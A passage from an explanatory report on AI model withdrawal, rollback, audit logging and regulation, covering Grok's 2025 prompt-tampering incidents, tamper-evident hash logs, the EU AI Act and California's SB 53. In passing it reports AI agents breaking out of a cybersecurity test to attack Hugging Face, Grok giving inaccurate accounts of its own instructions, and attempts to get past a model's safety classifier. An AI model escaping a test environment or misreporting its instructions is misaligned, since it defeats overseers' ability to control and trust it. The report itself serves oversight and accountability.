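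A replacement model can also break working software. When Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in July 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) warned that the new models would ignore custom temperature settings and reject requests with certain repetition penalties. Rejected requests would cause errors, so engineers would know what to fix. But a company that had set a low temperature to keep its answers consistent might not notice that the setting no longer worked.

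Some withdrawals stop work that protects people. For two weeks, none of the security specialists approved for Mythos could use it to search for flaws. In an open letter quoted by Steptoe, security leaders led by Alex Stamos complained that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". A pharmacy that lost a model it relied on to flag dangerous drug combinations would need someone with the time and knowledge to check prescriptions by hand, and it might no longer have that person if it had cut staff because the model worked well.

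### Models that people have already downloaded

A company can't withdraw a model in this way after publishing its weights. Everyone who downloads them has a complete copy that works without contacting the company. The company can delete its download page and ask other websites to remove their copies, but that doesn't affect copies on people's computers. The company can also release a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want the dangerous behaviour will keep the old one.

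O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to models that a company or its partners still control, and describe such restrictions on open models as "largely unenforceable". The same problem arises if someone steals the weights. Leaked weights can also endanger other companies' models. In one of the paper's invented cases, people use a leaked model to develop attacks that defeat the filters on another company's more capable model, and that company has to withdraw it.

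Cloud providers offer some control, because most large-scale AI services run in big data centres. A provider could refuse to run a dangerous open model, or help trace who had been running it. Neither measure would do much about a small model running on somebody's laptop.

An open model also remains available when a provider stops offering it. On 21 July 2026 Google Cloud announced that it would stop offering 16 open models in October, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.3. Customers who depend on one of them can move it to another provider or to their own servers, which Fable's customers could not do in June. Published weights protect customers well against losing a model, but they leave the public with little protection against a dangerous one, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

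### Making a withdrawal less damaging

| Design | Benefit | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallback | Customers' services keep running | The fallback has the same fault, or the same event removes both models |
| Advance notice | Customers have time to test a replacement | The danger is urgent |
| Partial restriction | Most people can keep using the model | The operator can't identify the dangerous users or requests |
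| Staged restoration | If the repair fails, fewer people are affected | Customers in later stages have to wait, perhaps without a date |

A customer can automate a fallback. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) describes software from the web company Vercel that tries a list of models in order. If Anthropic refuses a request to Fable, the software tries the next models on the list, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and then Claude Sonnet 5.

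Opus 4.8 would have worked as a fallback in June, because the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, but neither model would help if Anthropic's whole service went down. If a model is unavailable for 19 days a year (5.2% of the time) and a second model is unavailable equally often for unrelated reasons, both will be unavailable on only about one day a year (0.052² × 365). Two models from the same supplier are more likely to fail together. Customers also have to test the second model regularly with their own prompts, for instance by sending it 1% of ordinary requests.

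Suppliers vary in how much notice they give. On 31 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September and suggested a replacement for each. It kept one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for individual subscribers who had paid for a year. Google Cloud gave 43 days' notice for xAI's Grok 4.1 models and three months for the 16 open models. In *Claude Fable 5*, AWS promised not to retire Fable before 9 June 2027 and to give it a final "legacy" period of at least six months. Such a promise helps customers plan around a supplier's own decisions, but in June the government overrode it within hours.

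Fable still has a partial restriction, which sends risky requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. McCann attributes that figure to the government's testers, but Anthropic's post attributes to them only a general judgement that the safeguards are strong. If 99% of attempts were blocked and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

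A better classifier alone could not have brought Fable back on 12 June, because the order restricted who could use the model, not what they could ask. A French programmer would have needed a licence even to ask for help with a recipe. The classifier could help only once the government was willing to reconsider the order.

Restoring a model in stages is useful because a repaired model can still behave badly, or differently from what customers remember. Zheng describes the restored Fable as the same model with updated classifiers. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained that it blocked answers to basic biology questions.

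A company that moved to Opus 4.8 in June should therefore treat the restored Fable as a new version. It could send Fable 5% of its requests at first and count how many are still answered by Opus. If Opus answers most of the programming questions sent to Fable, the company has little reason to switch back yet.

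## What must be recorded, and why should anyone trust the record?

Customers knew that the restored Fable had a new classifier because Anthropic announced it. Operators make many changes without announcing them, so anyone who later wants to know what happened depends on audit records. A change record shows what was changed, who changed it and who approved it, and a run record shows what the system received, did and returned on one occasion. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice had to explain changes to its chatbot Grok, and its explanations left out much of what a good change record contains.

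### Two changes to Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. The next day xAI, which owns X, explained that someone had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and the person who made it had bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

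xAI promised three remedies, according to the statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. By then xAI had reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. But it did not name the person, quote the new instruction or explain how the review had failed.

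This was the second such incident in about three months. In February 2025, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) both misdate that incident to February 2024. A dated public list of changes would make such mistakes easier to avoid.

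Grok's fault in July had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, which brought outdated instructions back into use. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". To find the cause, xAI's engineers experimented with removing instructions, as Anthropic's later did with Claude Code's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the three lines that xAI's engineers blamed: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging. With these instructions, Grok tended to echo extremist posts.

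| Question | Change of 14 May | Change of 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | An instruction about a political topic; wording not disclosed | Code that brought back old instructions; three lines disclosed |
| Who made the change? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who approved it? | Apparently nobody, since it bypassed review | Not disclosed |
| How long was it live? | Several hours, according to Heise | 16 hours |
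| Why did the checks fail? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

An internal change record should contain the answers to all of these questions and the exact text before and after the change. xAI may well have had such a record, but outsiders had only what the company chose to publish.

### Making the rules hard to bypass

xAI had a review rule in May, but its systems evidently accepted a prompt that nobody had reviewed. To prevent this, the operator can make its servers reject any prompt without two digital signatures, one from the author and one from a second person who approved it. A signature is a number that software calculates from the exact text and from a secret key that only the signer holds. The servers can check the signature without knowing the key. If someone alters even a comma afterwards, the check fails, and the servers keep using the previous prompt.

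Signing each instruction separately might not have stopped the July fault, because the outdated instructions had presumably passed a review and their old signatures would still have been valid. It is safer to sign the whole served configuration, including the code that assembles the prompt. The operator should also withdraw the signatures of retired configurations, except the few it keeps ready for a rollback. The program that checks signatures needs the same protection, or someone could switch the check off.

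These rules do little if the second person approves everything without reading it. They are also too slow for some emergencies. If an engineer working alone at 3 a.m. sees the chatbot recommending fatal doses, they shouldn't have to wake a colleague before stopping it. The operator therefore needs an emergency exception with its own rules.

Emergency access could last an hour and allow only a few actions, such as switching off a function or returning to a recent configuration. A second person should still have to approve new instructions, because they can make the chatbot say almost anything. This rule would have been a small burden for OpenAI when it edited GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night, since several engineers were probably working on the problem. Whoever changed Grok at 3:15 a.m. would have needed someone else to agree to the change.

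Whenever someone uses emergency access, software should immediately alert several colleagues and save the details where that person can't edit them. One of those colleagues should review the action by the next working day. If nobody does, the software should alert a manager. It should not undo the action automatically, because that could switch a dangerous function back on.

### What published prompts leave out

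In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. xAI updated that history on GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Anyone who checked it during the 16-hour fault in July would have missed an instruction that Grok was following.

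Publishing a prompt after an incident may not show what the prompt said at the time. Heise looked at the prompts that xAI released in May and found mostly technical instructions, with no evidence of political influence, which is what one would expect if xAI had already removed the offending instruction.

Even an accurate, current published prompt can be incomplete. xAI writes its published prompts in Jinja, a template language that lets software fill in parts of the text for each request. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, but they omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use and don't apply to products that developers build on Claude. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published the system prompts of their leading models.

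Some behaviour also comes from parts of the system that no prompt describes. In July 2025, people asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When people asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and links to the instructions the company added in response, which told Grok to rely on its own analysis. Someone who read only the earlier prompt would have had trouble predicting either behaviour, because both also depended on the model's training and the search results.

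Published prompts are still useful. Willison could spot the missing line only because xAI had published a prompt history to compare with its explanation. He could also see that xAI later added "even when asked" to one of its new instructions, a detail that a press statement would probably have left out.

### The record of one agent run

A change record can show which version was live, but not what that version did for a particular person. A useful record of the run in which the repair agent confused flat 12 with flat 21 might look like this.

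| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 80417, 14 October 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:46 |
| User and cohort | Tenant T-3381, in the 5% of tenants on the new version |
| Served configuration | Number 42 |
| Input | "The boiler in flat 12 is broken. I'm away Tuesday to Thursday." |
| Retrieved material | Search for "flat 12 boiler": file on flat 21 (relevance 0.91), file on flat 12 (relevance 0.88) |
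| Tool calls and results | 09:14:15, edit schedule for flat 21: saved<br>09:14:22, open ticket for flat 21: ticket 5507<br>09:14:31, pay $300 deposit: accepted<br>09:14:45, email tenant of flat 21: sent |
| Approvals | Payment allowed automatically under the $500 limit; no human approval |
| Output | Email: "An engineer will come on Friday. Flat 12 will be empty from Tuesday to Thursday." |

The tenant wrote "flat 12", and the number 21 first appears at the top of the search results. The retrieved material therefore lets an investigator see that the search engine ranked the wrong file first. An investigator who had only the tenant's message and the final output would probably blame the model. The model may still be partly at fault, because it also had the right file and didn't use it.

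The record should include the retrieved text as it was at the time, or at least identify the exact version. If someone corrected the file on flat 21 a week later, an investigator who looked it up would find nothing wrong. "Number 42" is meaningless unless the operator keeps a description of that configuration for as long as any record refers to it. For tool results, the record should distinguish a payment that failed from one that never received a reply.

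The same fields help the operator find other people who were affected. The operator could search for runs on configuration 42 in which the agent acted on a flat the tenant had not mentioned. If 30 such runs appear on the new version and none on the old one, the new version is a likely cause, and the operator knows which 30 people to contact.

### A shared format that is still changing

If every company uses its own names for these fields, an auditor has to learn a new format for each company. OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for monitoring software, and its conventions for generative AI cover much of the table. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for the requested model, the model that generated the response, the temperature, the retrieved documents with their relevance scores, and each tool call with its result. *Semantic Conventions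 for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name and version.

These conventions make the most revealing fields "opt-in", though, so by default software that follows them doesn't store the user's messages, the system prompt, the model's answers, the retrieved documents or the details of tool calls. A default record of run 80417 would show which tools the agent called and when, but not the flat, the amount or the recipient of the email. The field lists for model calls, retrieval and tools also have no entry for a human approval or a release cohort, so the operator would have to add those fields.

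The operator should record which group of servers handled each request as well as which model answered, because the model name alone would not reveal every routing fault. In Anthropic's 2025 misrouting, the wrong servers were apparently running the requested model, Sonnet 4, so the requested and actual model names would have matched.

These conventions were still unfinished in the summer of 2026. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository, created in May 2026, and their old page now contains only a notice of the move (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August.

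Programs that claim to follow the conventions can produce different records. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, ranked more than a dozen of them in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*. Some replaced the standard names with their own, and one stored numbers as text. Groves warned that a wrong name can make a chart show zero without any error message. An auditor searching for payments over $200 might likewise find none because they are stored under a different name. Groves advised engineers to inspect the raw records instead of trusting a claim of compatibility.

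### Why a replay can turn out differently

With a complete record, an engineer can send the same input to the same configuration and see whether the fault returns. Storing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, helps to repeat them. But using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely", as OpenTelemetry puts it, because arithmetic on shared servers still varies slightly. During Anthropic's compiler fault, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

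Repairs to the surrounding software also make old answers harder to reproduce. After that fault, Anthropic replaced its shortcut for finding the most likely tokens with an exact method. It noted that the new method may admit slightly different tokens at the edge of the permitted range. Someone who replayed an August 2025 request with the same weights could therefore get a different answer.

An agent is harder to replay because the world it acts on has changed since the first run. The contractor may have no free appointments left, and a careless replay would pay a second deposit. Engineers can instead give the agent the stored results of its earlier tool calls, but this works only while the agent repeats the same calls, because a new call has no stored result. If the agent has a 98% chance of making the same choice at each of 20 steps, it has only a 67% chance of following the whole path (0.98²⁰).

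Engineers can learn more from many replays than from one. They could run the flat 12 request 100 times with the stored search results, and 100 times with the right file listed first. If the agent picks the wrong flat 30 times in the first set and once in the second, the order of the search results almost certainly contributed to the mistake. The original record remains the evidence of what the agent did on 14 October.

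### Asking the model for its reasons

A model's own explanation of a mistake is no substitute for these records. Engadget reports that when CNBC asked Grok during the May incident whether it was specifically programmed to promote "white genocide", Grok denied it. xAI later admitted that the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response. Around the time of that admission, Grok told a user that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, a description that xAI's statement did not use. Grok could search posts on X, so it may have repeated guesses people had made there.

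A language model explains an earlier answer the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what is plausible. The explanation may be right, but it isn't necessarily based on what caused the answer. If the agent from run 80417 were asked about its mistake, it might give a believable apology for misreading the tenant's message, even though the record points to the search results. Qi and colleagues warn that an agent's explanations can make people trust it too much if they don't reflect how it reached its decision.

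Leading questions make the problem worse. A user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, whether its prompt told it to keep the prompt secret, and it answered "Yes". Willison first reported this as a deliberate restriction, but later added that a display fault might have hidden the prompt. The model might instead have found a different version's prompt through a search.

A model's stated reasons are still worth storing because they can suggest what to test, but they belong in the record's output field, with the email and the chat replies. Grok 4's web searches were better evidence of why it repeated Musk's views, because a search query is an action rather than the system's claim about itself.

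### How to make a log tamper-evident

An employee who can bypass the review of a prompt may also be able to delete the log entry about it. The operator could copy its logs to a machine that can't overwrite old data, but outsiders would then have to trust that machine and whoever runs it. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders check for later changes themselves.

The simplest kind links the entries with hashes. The hash functions that operators use to sort users into buckets need only give well-mixed numbers. Here the function must also make it practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. A typical hash is 32 bytes long. The software hashes the first entry, then joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the result, and so on:

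*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁), and *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ) for every later entry

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Suppose someone changes the $300 deposit in entry 3 to $30. This changes *h*₃, which changes *h*₄ and every hash after it. Anyone who kept the original final hash can recalculate the chain and see that the new one doesn't match.

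The chain gives no protection if the operator has the only copy of the final hash. A forger could change entry 3 and recalculate all the later hashes, which takes a laptop seconds for a million entries, and the altered log would still be consistent. Someone other than the operator must therefore hold a recent hash.

Checking a chain is also slow. To confirm that entry 3 belongs to a million-entry log, a checker has to work through every later entry. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* points out that an important entry may be years old, with billions of entries after it.

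A hash tree makes this check much shorter. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the four results in two pairs, then hashes those two results together to get a single "tree head". To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies record 3 and two hashes: the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The checker then does the following:

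1. Hash record 3.
2. Join this to the hash of record 4 and hash the pair.
3. Join the combined hash of records 1 and 2 to that result, and hash again.
4. Compare the result with the tree head they already hold.

If the two match, record 3 is in the log and nobody has altered it since the checker received the tree head. Each doubling of the log adds one more hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

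The operator must also prove that it has only added entries, never changed or removed any. Suppose a checker holds the tree head from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker appends this to the old tree head, hashes the pair and compares the result with the new tree head. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged.

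In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) present a tree data structure for logs whose keeper can't be trusted. Auditors repeatedly challenge the keeper to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log agrees with earlier versions. On 2009 hardware, their program handled more than 1,750 new events a second, or about 150 million a day, which would be enough for many AI services.

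Certificate Transparency, an internet standard for public logs, uses the same kind of tree. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate from a company that vouches for the site's identity. If such a company mistakenly issues a certificate for the bank's site to a thief, the bank can find it in the public logs. Independent monitors and auditors check that log operators follow the rules.

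### What these proofs leave open

A hash tree can't prove that the operator logged every event. If the repair agent paid a deposit without writing an entry, all the hashes would still match. Crosby and Wallach similarly limit their guarantee to events logged before the log's keeper became dishonest, and they assume that the programs sending the events are honest.

Other people's records can reveal missing entries. If the agent's log contains 998 payments in October and the bank statement lists 1,000, two are missing. For events that no one else records, such as a chatbot's advice about ibuprofen, the operator could give the user a signed receipt with each answer. The user could later ask for proof that the log contains the matching entry. If the operator had dropped a random 1% of its entries, 300 users who checked would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But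 if it had dropped a single embarrassing answer, only the user who received that answer could find out.

The hashes can't prove that an entry was true when the operator wrote it, either. A colleague may use a manager's account to approve a payment while the manager is on holiday, and the log will show the manager's approval. Entries may also be wrong by accident. If the software records the version it was supposed to use, a routing fault will produce thousands of false entries. It is therefore better for each server to record the version it has actually loaded, and for approvers to sign with their own keys.

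A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, showing a complete one to a regulator and giving customers another that leaves out an incident. Each log would pass the tests on its own, so the people who hold the tree heads need to compare them.

### Outside witnesses and auditors

An outside witness makes it harder for the operator to keep two logs. Every ten minutes, the operator sends the witness its latest tree head, with proof that the new log extends the previous one. The witness checks the proof, signs the tree head and publishes it. The tree heads total less than 5 kilobytes a day (144 × 32 bytes), so several universities or consumer groups could each act as a witness cheaply. The operator could still alter an entry before sending the next tree head, but any later change to that entry would be caught.

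Witnesses don't need to read the entries, which is an advantage when they contain private conversations. But the operator should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone who suspected that an entry was "flat 12 is empty" could hash those words and see whether the result matched a hash in a proof.

Auditors need much more access than witnesses because they have to judge whether the entries are true and whether the system behaved properly. They should choose which records to inspect after the operator has committed to a tree head. If the operator picks the records, it can leave out the worst ones. If the agent paid more than its limit without approval in 0.1% of runs, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such payment (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

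In describing such logs, Google separates the checks that each user's software can do from those that require downloading all the data, and it expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do the latter. An auditor of an AI operator would also want to see the change records and bank statements and to send test questions to stored configurations, which few users could do even if the operator let them.

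### What to do about private conversations

The details that help an investigator are often the ones people most want to keep private. The record of run 80417 shows when a flat will be empty. A medical chatbot's record would contain diagnoses, and a programming assistant's might contain passwords. A thief or a curious employee could read whatever the operator stores, but if it stores none of these details, nobody can show what the chatbot told a patient.

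Anthropic faced this conflict when it investigated the Claude faults of August and September 2025. It acknowledged that its limits on reading conversations protected users but kept engineers from examining the ones they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. It did not estimate how many days this added, and the limits were only one of several causes of the delay, so this isn't strong evidence that staff should be able to read everything.

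Redaction removes personal details before storage, but it can also remove evidence of the fault. If software replaces both "flat 12" and "flat 21" with "[address]", the record of run 80417 will look normal. Consistent substitutes, such as "address A" and "address B", would be better because an investigator could still see that the agent acted on the wrong address. Automatic redaction will also miss some personal details, and may remove a tenant's name but leave in a description of their rare illness.

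Deleting records sooner limits how much a thief can steal at once. An operator could delete the text of conversations after 30 days and keep only times, versions and tool names for longer, subject to any legal minimum. But the fault that a user found in Codex had apparently been live for 99 days, so conversations from its first two months would already have been deleted. As soon as somebody reports a serious problem, the operator should therefore stop deleting records that might be relevant.

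With controlled access, the operator keeps the text but lets very few people read it. OpenTelemetry recommends that live services with sensitive data store the text separately and put only a reference to it in the monitoring record, so that each can have its own access rules. An engineer might get access to 50 conversations for one day, after a colleague approves the reason. Each time the engineer opened a conversation, the software would add an entry to the tamper-evident log. These controls slow the investigation somewhat, but probably much less than having no text at all would.

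Separate storage also lets a company delete a conversation without breaking a hash tree, because the tree contains only the conversation's hash. When a tenant asks the company to delete their messages, it deletes the text and the random number but leaves the hash in the tree. An auditor can still see that a record existed but can no longer read it. Because a company could use deletion to hide mistakes, it should also log who requested each deletion and why. If it normally deletes 0.5% of conversations but has deleted 30% of those from the day of an incident, an auditor should ask for an explanation.

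Many faults can be investigated without reading conversations. Anthropic wrote that it had no clear way to connect users' complaints to its recent changes. If each thumbs-down had been recorded with the configuration number and server group that produced the answer, engineers could have compared complaint rates across servers. If 2% of answers from the correct servers and 6% from the wrong ones had received a thumbs-down, about 500 rated answers from each would have been enough to notice the difference. This wouldn't work for the flattery in GPT-4o, which users rated highly, so for faults like that somebody still has to read what the model wrote.

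## What do laws and standards require?

Many legal duties depend on what an AI system is for. From December 2027, for example, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will break European law if its system helps to choose job applicants, but probably not if the system is an ordinary chatbot. Some of the most detailed duties have yet to take effect, and those in force in November 2026 mainly concern serious incidents and the largest models. Proposals in California and in Congress would let a government order an emergency shutdown.

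### Europe's rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI that keeps a product such as a lift safe. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because someone asks it a medical question, so these duties would not have covered the faults in GPT-4o, Claude Code or Grok.

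Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The EU AI Act calls the software company the *provider* and the supermarket chain the *deployer*. A company that builds such a program for its own use is both. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the supermarket chain can also become a provider if it puts its own name on the program or substantially modifies it.

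| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
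| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider, or the deployer if it can't reach the provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Article 12 leaves most of the content of the logs to the provider, but the logs must help people find risks and "substantial modifications", meaning major changes the provider had not planned when the system was first assessed. Only systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, have a list of minimum entries: the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The provider of a ranking program could log every score without recording which prompt or weights produced it, but would then struggle to show that the logs reveal modifications. Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires a tamper-evident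 log.

Keeping logs for six months would have covered the 99 days that the Codex fault apparently lasted, but it may be too short for a rejected applicant who learns a year later that the program marked down foreign degrees. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so some providers will have to keep logs for longer, but data-protection law can make them delete the logs sooner. A national authority can ask the provider for the logs if it gives reasons.

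Under Article 14, the supermarket's recruiters must be able to ignore or reverse a ranking, and to stop the program with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". This is easy for a ranking program, because the recruiters can go back to reading applications themselves. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to contact applicants the program has already wrongly rejected.

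Article 20 comes closest to requiring a rollback. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Returning to an earlier version that met the rules would be one way to correct it, but the provider can choose another, and the Act sets no deadline for getting an earlier version running again. If the supermarket has reason to think the program endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

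Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days after it learns of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of infrastructure.

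The same article requires the provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system as part of its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An engineer who quickly overwrites a faulty version could destroy evidence that investigators need, so providers should store the complete faulty configuration before they replace it.

The original Act would have applied most of these duties from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The Omnibus, now in force, moved the high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

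The delay is understandable, because without standards companies would have had to guess what an adequate log or stop button looks like. But it also gives providers a reason to keep old designs, because systems on sale before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities have to comply eventually. The provider of the ranking program could therefore postpone its duties by leaving an old version unchanged, even if a newer one would be fairer.

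### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Companies that supply the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

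The European Commission can now demand documents from a company and test its model, either itself or through experts. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. According to Orrick, the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

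The EU already has the legal power to take a model off its market. This power is better suited to problems that officials can study for weeks than to those that need a response within hours. The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk after its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, and it can start with a structured dialogue in which the company may offer remedies. A withdrawal would also apply only in the EU, so people elsewhere could keep using the model.

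### Incident reports and audits in American states

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026), so most of its binding rules for large models come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Mills, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, 2026). The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

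That term covers few incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that they must generally involve a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has become real. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows the catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

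None of the seven faults that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025 and 2026 seems to meet this test. The test may also exclude much more alarming events, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. CalMatters reports that campaigners want a lower threshold so that companies would have to report such attacks.

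The California Legislature exempted the reports that companies make under SB 53 from the state's public-records law, so the public may not see them. It left enforcement to the attorney general. Secrecy is reasonable for a report that describes how to steal a model's weights, but it also prevents customers from using SB 53 to find out whether a model they rely on had a recent incident.

Illinois and New York have laws similar to California's SB 53, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds audits, which could matter more than another reporting duty because SB 53 relies heavily on documents that companies write about themselves. An auditor who could compare a company's published safety plan with its change records might find releases that the company made without the promised tests.

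### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, covers rollback and shutdown more directly than SB 53 does, but it is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The "manage" function means acting on risks that an organisation has already identified and measured.

An organisation that follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework first decides whether the system should go ahead. It then maintains ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and names the people responsible for doing so. "Supersede" can include going back to an older version. After release, the organisation follows a plan for monitoring, user feedback, incident response, recovery, changes and retirement.

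The framework sets no time limits for any of this, so an operator that takes a week to restore an old model could follow it as faithfully as one that takes ten minutes. The framework is most useful as a checklist for an organisation that has no plan.

A presidential order of 2 June 2026 came closer to a limited release. Slaughter and May describe a voluntary arrangement in which the government could access a leading model 30 days before its broader release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but officials shortened the period after companies objected. The government would look for dangers such as hacking ability, so its early access would not replace a canary release.

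### A medical update approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more practical way to control changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This can delay improvements that come from retraining software. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another application.

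FDA guidance divides the plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In a hypothetical example, a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs so that a radiologist sees those patients first. The approved version detects 92% of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy images. The company expects hospitals to buy a new kind of scanner, whose images the software has never processed.

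The plan allows the company to retrain the software on images from the new scanner, but not to add other diseases or start reading children's X-rays. Under the protocol, the company must test each retrained version on 2,000 images kept out of training, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. The whole margin of error must lie above 90% for the share of collapsed lungs found and below 12% for the false alarm rate. According to the risk assessment, retraining could make the software worse on images from older scanners, so each version must also pass the same test on those images.

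Suppose the retrained version finds 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 94%. With the margin of error, the range is about 91.7% to 96.3%, so the version passes. If it also raises false alarms on 9% of the 1,600 healthy images, the range is 7.6% to 10.4%, and the version passes that test too. If it does equally well on the older scanners, the company can release it, record the results and tell hospitals what has changed.

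A version that found only 368 of the 400 cases, or 92%, would match the old version's score but still fail. With so few cases, its margin of error would extend down to about 89.3%, below the 90% limit. The company could test the version on more images, but it could not lower the limit to 89% after seeing the result, because the FDA approved the limit beforehand.

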